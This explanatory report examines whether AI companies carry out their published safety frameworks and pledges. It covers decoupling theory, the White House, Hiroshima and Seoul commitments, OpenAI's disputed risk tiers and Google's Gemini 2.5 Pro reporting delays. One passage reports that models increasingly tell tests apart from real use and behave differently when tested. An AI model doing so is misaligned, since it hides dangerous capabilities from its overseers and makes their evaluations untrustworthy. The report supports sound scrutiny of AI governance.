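# AI Safety Policies Left Unchanged but Not Carried Out

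## What does it mean not to carry out an unchanged safety policy?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish policies on how they will test those models for severe risks and what they will do if a test finds something dangerous. Many have also signed public pledges to governments. Most of these promises are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to give some of them legal force. Sometimes a company does less than its policy or pledge requires without changing the text. Disputes about this have concerned late or missing safety reports, tests on a different version of the model from the one released to the public, shortened testing, and missing safeguards that a policy appeared to require.

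One such dispute, from 2026, concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published it in May to comply with SB 53, a California law in force since January that requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving it a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The framework stayed on OpenAI's website, but the safety reports for these models contain no tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance.

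### Releases, reports and frameworks

Before releasing a model, a company trains it for weeks or months, adjusting its internal numbers in small steps and saving copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Outside testers may receive an early checkpoint while training continues. They are then testing a version similar to the one the public later uses, and how similar depends on what the company changed in between.

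Deployment, meaning making a model available for use, also comes in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, when the company keeps a model inside an isolated computing environment, from internal deployment to its own staff and external deployment to everyone else. External deployment can also happen in steps. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went first to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, and only on 9 July to the public. The deadline for a promise to do something "before deployment" therefore depends on which step counts as deployment, and companies and their critics disagree about whether internal use or "experimental" public access does.

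AI companies normally publish a system card with each release, covering the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. According to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 external experts in the card for GPT-5. But the company writes the card and chooses what goes into it, and no independent auditor has to approve it. The card is still most outsiders' main source of information about the testing.

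A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards each level of risk triggers. It applies across models and mostly takes an if-then form: if a model has a certain capability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before proceeding. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than twice as many as a year before. They describe the tests and safeguards as ones that developers "intend to implement", which leaves open whether any developer has implemented them.

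Companies often do report acting on these policies. OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, includes the risk levels High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. A year earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reported adding protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

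### Decoupling

Sociologists have called the gap between policy and conduct "decoupling" since the 1970s. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes, stated goals and written policies) from its members' daily work. Earlier theory held that organisations build formal structure because it coordinates work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt certain structures because courts, investors, governments and the public expect any responsible organisation to have them. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures do anything. In one of their examples, which concerns a safety rule, firms put up No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement" because a building without them invites a charge of negligence.

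Meyer and Rowan use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its actual practice. It starts when the adopted rules interfere with the work, either because a general rule fits a particular case badly or because following it takes time and money. Enforcing the rule on everyone would expose the mismatch, so the organisation keeps the rule on paper but lets people work differently. Managers look less closely, goals become vague, and inspections become a formality.

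Nonperformance is a single failure to do what a commitment in force requires, without amending or withdrawing the commitment. One missed report is nonperformance and does not amount to decoupling, but repeated nonperformance of the same commitment is evidence of it.

Neither term implies bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that the confidence people place in a decoupled organisation is "in no way fraudulent", since its members often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that decoupling could be deliberate or could emerge from uncoordinated local decisions. An AI company whose launch team had never read what its policy team published would be an example of the emergent kind.

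The theory only partly fits AI developers. Meyer and Rowan expected practice to be decoupled from plans where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and less so where customers can inspect the product, as with cars. Both conditions apply to AI models. Users can quickly tell whether a model writes decent code, but they have no practical way to find out whether anyone properly tested whether it helps people make nerve agents. If the theory holds, a company's practice should follow its plans closely in commercial work and only loosely in safety work, but confirming this would take evidence about particular companies.

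*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation does not carry out its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it does but the policy fails to serve its purpose. A company that promises to test its models for dangerous biological skills and skips the test is an example of policy–practice decoupling. If the company runs the test as promised, but the model recognises the test and behaves differently from the way it would in real use, the result is means–ends decoupling. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

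Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling more common and more consequential than policy–practice decoupling, and in AI safety they may well be right. But the two are different problems, and Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object even to the shared name. An organisation that ignores its own policy risks its legitimacy once observers start checking, and they can penalise it. An ineffective policy needs better technical work, which compliance checks cannot supply. Nonperformance is entirely a matter of policy–practice decoupling. Judging whether a faithfully executed safety policy makes anyone safer requires other evidence.

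Haack and Schoeneborn add, in the companies' favour, that a gap between policy and practice may be temporary. Firms sometimes announce standards they do not yet meet, which this literature calls "aspirational talk", and critics then hold them to their words until practice catches up. A safety framework in its first year could be a promise of this sort. This defence works best for stated plans and badly for steps a company says it will take before each release, because the release then goes ahead without them.

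### What nonperformance is easily confused with

Formal revision is a published change to the text of a policy or commitment. A company that openly lowers its requirements may deserve criticism, and anyone can compare the two versions and criticize the change, but the company does not break the new text by following it. OpenAI announced from the start that it would update the Frontier Governance Framework as models, tests and regulations changed. A revision does not undo an earlier failure, so a company that missed a report due in March and dropped the requirement in April still failed to carry out its policy in March.

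Other companies never made the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores what companies commit to on paper, and on corporate governance it gives Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. A low score is not evidence that a company failed to carry out its policy. The study cautions that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance, and vice versa. Counting broken promises also favors companies that promise less, because a company that promised nothing will have a clean record even if it tests less than its rivals.

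Lateness needs its own category because a late company eventually does what it promised. Suppose a company promises to publish a system card on a model's release day but publishes it four weeks later. For those four weeks, it has not kept its promise, and people are using the model without the information it had promised them. Once the card is out, the case should be recorded as late, since calling the report missing would be wrong and calling the promise kept would hide the delay. If a commitment names no date, calling the company late requires an argument about what the promise was for.

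A company that does only the minimum its commitment requires has still carried it out. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the foundation controlling it would, within a year, add one director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. About six weeks before the deadline it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page by critics of the company, graded this as meeting the minimum "but not the intent". It may be fair to object that the commitment required too little or that OpenAI honoured it grudgingly, but even by the critics' account OpenAI did what it had agreed to do.

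### A test in five parts

Five questions separate nonperformance from its neighbours:

1. Was the commitment in force at the time?
2. Did it cover this model?
3. What act did it require?
4. By when?
5. What shows that the act was not done?

Whether OpenAI's missing risk tiers count as a failure to carry out its framework depends on whether the framework covered each release. It dates from May, before all three releases, so it was in force. Nolan and Forlini say it covered each new model, which GPT-6 Astra plainly was. The June preview of GPT-5.6 is more arguable, since only selected partners could use it.

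The main disagreement is over what OpenAI was required to do. OpenAI committed to assigning tiers, and the Midas Project holds that it also committed to publishing the assessments. A company could meet one of these duties in an internal memo while failing the other. In reply, OpenAI points to the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach and under which it published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. That is a reasonable answer for cyber offence, given the public Critical rating for Astra, although a rating under one policy is not a tier under another. It is a much weaker answer for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

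The sensible reading is that tiers are due by release day, because they decide which safeguards a model needs before it is released. The system cards have no section for any of the four categories and don't mention tiers, so OpenAI did not publish the tiers there. It may still have assigned them internally without publishing them.

### Labels for the evidence

Claims about nonperformance rest on very uneven evidence, and four labels help to keep it apart:

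- Admitted: the company has acknowledged that it did not do the act.
- Documented: public records that anyone can check show that the company did not do it.
- Reported by unnamed sources: journalists rely on people whose identity they withhold.
- Alleged and disputed: a named critic makes the accusation, and the company denies it or reads the commitment differently.

The labels apply to individual claims, so one case can have several. In the OpenAI case, it is documented that the system cards contain no risk tiers. The claim that OpenAI broke its framework and SB 53 by omitting them is alleged and disputed. Nothing in the case is admitted, and a company's refusal to answer a reporter does not count as an admission.

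A company's admission is usually the best evidence that something did not happen, but the company chooses how to describe the lapse and may call it a misunderstanding of its own policy. Unnamed sources are harder to weigh because readers cannot check what they know or what they want, but employees who would lose their jobs by speaking openly may be the only people who saw how long the testing took. Agreement among several of these sources is stronger evidence if they saw the events separately.

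Anyone can see that a report is missing, but a company's website won't show that it skipped a test or ran one on the wrong checkpoint. Cases documented from public records will therefore overrepresent paperwork failures and underrepresent failures of testing or safeguards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) starts from the problem that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all, and proposes that companies bring in outside reviewers to check. By the spring of 2025, two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

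## What did the companies promise in writing?

The large AI companies have made safety promises in pledges to the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct from the same year, in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and in their own safety frameworks. The wording of these documents differs enough that one can cover a release that another doesn't. Very few of the clauses contain a date.

### The White House commitments

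Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary pledges to the US government in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The pledges range from watermarking AI-generated images to working on climate change. In the sixth, which is the most relevant here, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). A report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of the adversarial testing the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. The company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

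In the first pledge, companies promise to red-team all major public releases within scope, using both independent experts and their own staff. Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The reporting pledge has no deadline. Its stated purpose is to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and a report published a month after people start using a model serves that purpose badly. The company also has most of the material by release day, since it needed the test results to decide on the release. The pledge is therefore most sensibly read as requiring publication on release day, but a company that publishes later can correctly say it never agreed to a date.

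Both pledges apply only to models "within scope", and the scope changed between the two rounds. The July pledges covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The wording of the reporting clause did not change.

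Suppose the strongest model on the market scores 90 on some overall measure of capability, and a rival's best model scores 70. If the rival releases a model that scores 80, the September rule covers it, but the July rule, read as a moving standard, does not. The September rule can also be the narrower one. If the market leader has an unreleased model that scores 100 and releases another that scores 95, the July rule covers the release because it beats everything on the market. The September rule arguably does not, because the company has already "produced" a more powerful model.

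It is unclear which rule binds the first seven companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that the White House modified the scope when the second group signed, but OpenAI reproduces the July wording on its website. The meaning of "current" is also unclear. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the July rule excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. If the threshold stays at that level, the rule covers nearly every major model released today, but if it rises as better models are released, a company that releases the world's second-best model owes no report.

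The companies "intend" the pledges to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The pledges were separate from President Biden's executive order on AI and outlasted it, as Wang and colleagues note. A company could now argue that laws such as SB 53 have replaced the reporting pledge, but that would not excuse a missing report from before those laws took effect.

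Wang and colleagues also found that the text gives no criteria that would settle whether a company has done enough. To score companies, they had to split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, seven of them about public reporting. They add that only the reporting pledge commits companies to publishing information. A company that does not disclose how it protects its models from theft may therefore still be keeping its security pledge.

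### The Hiroshima code

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023. The third action in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* says developers should publish transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" and keep them up to date. This is broader than either White House rule because it includes releases that don't outperform earlier models. Developers should also test at several checkpoints, particularly before deployment, and disclose their risk management policies.

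However, governments wrote the code, and almost every action in it is one that organisations "should" take. It becomes a company's own promise only if the company endorses it, and even then the wording is closer to guidance than to a commitment.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, helped the G7 set up a way to monitor use of the code. The OECD describes it as a voluntary framework in which organisations report their practices and anyone can browse the results. Filling in the form takes three to four hours, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations in that first group, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. These reports cover an organisation's general practices, so they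 don't replace a report on a particular model.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The only promise in the text with a calendar deadline was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

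*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, applies to "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model therefore only has to equal the best to be covered, whereas the July White House rule required it to be better. A weaker company's new flagship can still fall outside the definition, as can a cheaper, smaller model from a leading company. The text includes no measure of capability for settling close cases.

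Paragraph I commits signatories to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The qualifier applies only to training, so a company may skip an assessment during training if it judges one inappropriate, but it must still do one before deployment. Companies are also to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", so paragraph I does not oblige them to bring in outside testers.

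Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Under paragraph IV, it sets out the processes it intends to follow if a model's risks reach those thresholds, including going ahead only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the strongest promise in the text, but outsiders would find a breach very hard to prove, because the company both chooses the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. They would need something like an internal assessment that the risk was too high, followed by a release.

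Paragraph VI commits signatories to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources for doing so. The text also seems to require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Signatories undertake to develop and deploy their models in accordance with the commitments, and paragraph VIII refers to each company's "adherence to that framework". But much of what paragraphs II to IV require is writing. Companies "set out" thresholds, "articulate" mitigations and describe processes they "intend to follow". On a literal reading, a company that published a framework and then ignored it would have adhered to much of the text.

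Paragraph VII is the main transparency clause. Signatories agree to disclose publicly how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except insofar as this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company weighs this for itself, but "insofar as" limits the exception to the harmful details. A company can therefore cut a passage on how to bypass its safeguards, but would struggle to justify publishing nothing. It should also share the more detailed information with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate".

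Paragraph I requires an assessment of each frontier model, and a general account of a company's methods cannot show whether it assessed a particular one, although a company might argue that paragraph VII calls only for such an account. The update that OpenAI (2025) published shortly before the French summit is a general account, which describes the Preparedness Framework and announces a revision for later in the year. In the preamble, signatories also affirm a list of current best practices that includes publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This phrase comes nearly word for word from the sixth White House pledge, without its scope rules, and extends the idea of public reporting to companies such as xAI that never signed that pledge.

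Paragraph VIII commits each company to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company may involve nobody, but then it has to say so.

Neither paragraph VII nor paragraph VIII sets a deadline, an omission that became important in the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

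### Changing practice without saying so

In the Seoul preamble, signatories also accept that their approaches to the commitments "may evolve in the future", and in that case they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". In the UK government's announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju singled out for praise the "emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science".

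Suppose a Seoul signatory's framework provides for three weeks of outside testing before each frontier release, but the company now allows four days and has published nothing about the change. When asked, it says its methods have changed. This is a poor defence because the company has broken a promise either way. If its methods have changed, it owed the public an update with reasons, and if they haven't, it failed to follow its own approach.

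The clause may not cover a single rushed launch, which could be a lapse rather than a change of approach. It also sets no deadline for an update, so a company could wait to see whether a new practice lasts before announcing it.

A company also falls short if it publishes a new text without the reasons the preamble calls for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that formal revisions had weakened the wording of both without clear justification. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to have external teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasoning when it formally removed its commitment to pause development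 unilaterally.

### What safety frameworks add

The Seoul text leaves each company to decide which dangers to test for, what results count as too dangerous, and who makes the decision. Safety frameworks are supposed to answer those questions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is among the more detailed, and the clauses described here come from its second version, dated April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

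Version 2 covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a risk level that existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release externally and some agents it uses only internally. Each covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and the results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. This group of OpenAI leaders also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is ambiguous. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level must have them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what they are. The meaning of one safeguard requirement was later disputed publicly.

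OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, but only for "major deployments", a term the disclosure clause does not define. The clause also gives no date for publication. The nearest thing to a deadline appears only in the blog post that announced the new version of the framework, where OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release".

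Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, so lowering safeguards quietly would be inconsistent with the framework.

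OpenAI also worded its plan to update the framework as an expectation, not a commitment. It wrote in version 2 that it would "expect to further update" the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If a Critical model arrived before the update, OpenAI would not have met its expectation, whereas releasing a High model without safeguards would break its commitment not to do so.

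Other companies' frameworks make different promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Anthropic and Microsoft commit to making information about their evaluations public, while Google DeepMind "aims" to tell governments about certain dangerous models and makes no commitment to publish evaluation results. A case against Google over a missing report therefore has to rest mainly on its pledges to governments. G42 promises detailed results of its capability evaluations at least every six months, but the reports go to its own executives and governance board, so outsiders would not notice if one were missing.

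### Can anyone tell whether a framework was followed?

The same study is the most detailed attempt to measure what the frameworks commit companies to. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

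Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

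The study concludes that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on giving numerical thresholds for risk. Many use terms such as "meaningful uplift" (a model giving real help to someone planning harm) without stating how much help is meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so an outsider could hardly show that it had broken this commitment by leaving such a system running.

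The study scores only the text of each framework, so a company that writes a good one and then ignores it can still score well. The researchers cite the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also excluded companies without a framework, including six that had promised to publish one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

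### The promises side by side

In the table, "none stated" means that the text contains no date, even where its purpose suggests one.

| Promise | Trigger | Required act | Deadline | Evidence that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, pledge 1 | Major public release of a model in scope | Internal and external red-teaming | None stated; the purpose implies before release | Admission, or accounts from staff or testers, that no such testing took place |
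| White House, pledge 6 | Significant public release of a model in scope | Publish a report on safety tests, limitations and societal risks | None stated; the purpose implies release day | No report, or a report without the listed contents |
| Hiroshima code, action 3 | Significant release by a company that endorses the code | Publish a transparency report and keep it current ("should") | None stated | No report, or one left out of date |
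| Seoul, opening promise | Signing the commitments | Publish a safety framework | The French summit, February 2025 | No framework by that date |
| Seoul, paragraph I | Any frontier model headed for deployment | Assess its risks | Before deployment | Internal records or an admission that no assessment took place in time |
| Seoul, paragraph IV | Mitigations cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | Do not develop or deploy the model | As soon as the company reaches that finding | An internal finding of excessive risk, followed by further development or release |
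| Seoul, paragraph VI | Signing the commitments | Adhere to I–V; assign roles and sufficient resources | Continuous | Staff accounts or documents showing unfilled roles or work left undone |
| Seoul, paragraph VII | Carrying out I–VI | Publish how, apart from sensitive details | None stated | No public account, and no plausible claim to the exception |
| Seoul, paragraph VIII | Signing the commitments | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | None stated | No explanation, not even that outsiders play no part |
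| Seoul, preamble | A change in the company's approach | Publish the change and the reasons | None stated | A lasting change in practice without a public update |
| Preparedness Framework v2, testing | A covered deployment | Run the automated tests and report to the Safety Advisory Group | Before deployment | Internal records, or an admission that the tests came late or never |
| Preparedness Framework v2, safeguards | A covered model reaches High | Put sufficient safeguards in place | Before deployment | A High rating and a release without the required safeguards |
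| Preparedness Framework v2, disclosure | A "major deployment" | Publish test results and the reasons for deploying | None in the framework; "with each frontier model release" in the announcement | No published findings when the model comes out |

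## Did Google break the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, published a first safety document 22 days later, and took five months to confirm publicly that a government body had tested the model. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their case is strongest on paragraph VIII, in which companies agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing their models. Google was late in meeting paragraph VII, the general transparency clause, though that clause has no deadline. Nobody has shown that Google broke paragraph I, which requires a risk assessment before deployment.

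### From the release to the technical report

Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops Gemini, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). The post introduced an "experimental version of 2.5 Pro" that led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out its models, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. The post gives scores for reasoning, mathematics and coding but does not mention safety testing.

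By 3 April, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and had explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background note by the campaign group PauseAI, dates free access for everyone to 25 March itself. Google's announcement does not support that date for the app, where access began with subscribers.

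Criticism began within days. The AI newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement. It based its criticism mainly on Google's White House pledge to report on significant public releases. Google had not answered Transformer's request for comment by publication.

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental".

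Google had still not published a report on 9 April, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the first of these statements. Google also had not answered the reporters' questions about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, although it had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini. The dates of these exchanges come from press reports, but most of the later dates can be checked against Google's own documents.

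Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April. Fortune put its length at six pages and TIME at eight. The card compares the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests of safety and tone. The main known safety limitations it lists are that the model refuses some harmless requests and that its refusals can sound "preachy". The card mentions tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but gives no results from them. It does not mention any testers from outside Google.

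Google replaced this card with a 17-page version on 28 April, according to TIME and PauseAI. The copy on Google's servers is from a further update dated 9 May, so it doesn't show when the 17-page version first appeared. PauseAI links to an archived copy from 2 May, which is consistent with the April date.

The longer version contained the missing results. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. According to the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the March model reached none of the critical levels but had passed the alert threshold for one, which concerns cutting the cost of major cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach that critical level, and it had sped up its work on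 safeguards. This information would probably have been more useful to users of the March model than knowing that its refusals could sound preachy.

In the same version, Google wrote that unnamed "third party external testers" had examined the model, including for chemical risks, which its own open-ended tests did not cover.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the longer report appeared in late June, "months after the full version was released". That is right only if the months are counted from March, because the report covers model versions up to one labelled 06-17, the same date as the report.

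A later edition from July, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the outside testing more fully. Google paid the groups and let them choose their own methods and turn off the model's safety filters. They tested a version called Preview 05-06 "for a number of weeks". Google said they included "civil society and commercial organizations" but again named none.

### "Experimental" and "once per model family"

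Doshi told TIME that Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Google would publish a model card at the production launch, with the results of safety tests it had already run. This policy is hard to accept for a model that Google had just given to its free users, because they faced whatever risks the model had, whether or not it was labeled experimental. It would be sensible for a trial with a few thousand volunteers.

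The 16 April card described the same model that had been public since March, under a different label. In a footnote to the 9 May card, Google explained that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the one it now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The benchmark scores in the April card also came from that model. Google may have needed time to finish its tests or write them up, but it was not waiting for a new version.

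To its credit, Google published the first model card earlier than Doshi's rule required, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a "preview" and two months before the technical report.

The "experimental" label helps Google even less under the White House pledge. Companies promised reports on significant "public releases", whether or not those releases count as deployment. Kavukcuoglu's announcement called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release".

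Google also wrote in the model card that it would publish a technical report only "once per model family's release", after the whole 2.5 series, including the smaller Flash models, became generally available. People who started using Pro on the first day therefore waited 84 days for the full report. This did less harm than it might have, since the severe-risk results came out in the updated card. The wait mainly delayed the account of outside testing.

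Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had another worry about the policy, reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). He feared that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to special purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Google later published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for an enhanced reasoning mode, so in at least one case it has not applied the policy as strictly as Bankston feared.

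In the April card, Google also promised to publish additional reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The first of these results appeared in the updated card, but by 9 May Google had removed the sentence about regular reports and instead wrote that it might update model cards "from time-to-time".

### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI began campaigning on the issue before the summer. Its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* set out the alleged violations and called a protest for 30 June, which the group expected to be its largest so far, with more than 100 people. PauseAI volunteers also emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

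PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) appeared on 29 August. TIME and Nolan both reported 60 signatories that day, and the letter's page now lists 63. Fourteen of them sit in the House of Commons and more than 20 in the House of Lords, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne. The rest are members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, as Nolan and Kahn had written in April 2025, but both news reports on the letter date it to February 2024.

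The signatories argue that Google promised at Seoul to test its models before deploying them, to be open about the testing, and to disclose whether governments took part. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model, without a safety report, later published a "minimal" model card with no substantive detail on external evaluations, and would not tell journalists whether UK AISI had been involved. The signatories reject the defence that the model was "experimental", because a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They also worry that if Google treats standards it helped to establish as optional, other companies will have little reason to take them seriously.

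The letter leaves out some facts that favour Google. It puts the first card "a month later" when the gap was 22 days, and it does not mention the longer card of 28 April or the technical report of June. Someone who read only the letter would think Google had published only one thin document. PauseAI's background note does include the later documents.

The signatories made three demands:

1. Google should define deployment so that it begins when the public can use a model.
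2. It should publish a specific timeline for safety reports on all future models.
3. It should state, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties tested the model, and exactly when.

These demands go further than the Seoul text, which does not define deployment, sets no deadline for reports, and does not clearly require a separate account of outside testing for each model. The requests are sensible, but Google could decline all three without breaking the commitments.

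PauseAI makes the narrower accusation in its background note, alleging that Google "violated the spirit" of paragraph I and "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. It does not separately accuse Google of violating paragraph VII, although the letter quotes that paragraph's promise of "public transparency".

### What Google and the British government replied

Google told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August a spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. The spokesperson added that Google's models undergo rigorous checks as part of their development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that this was true of Gemini 2.5. The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers.

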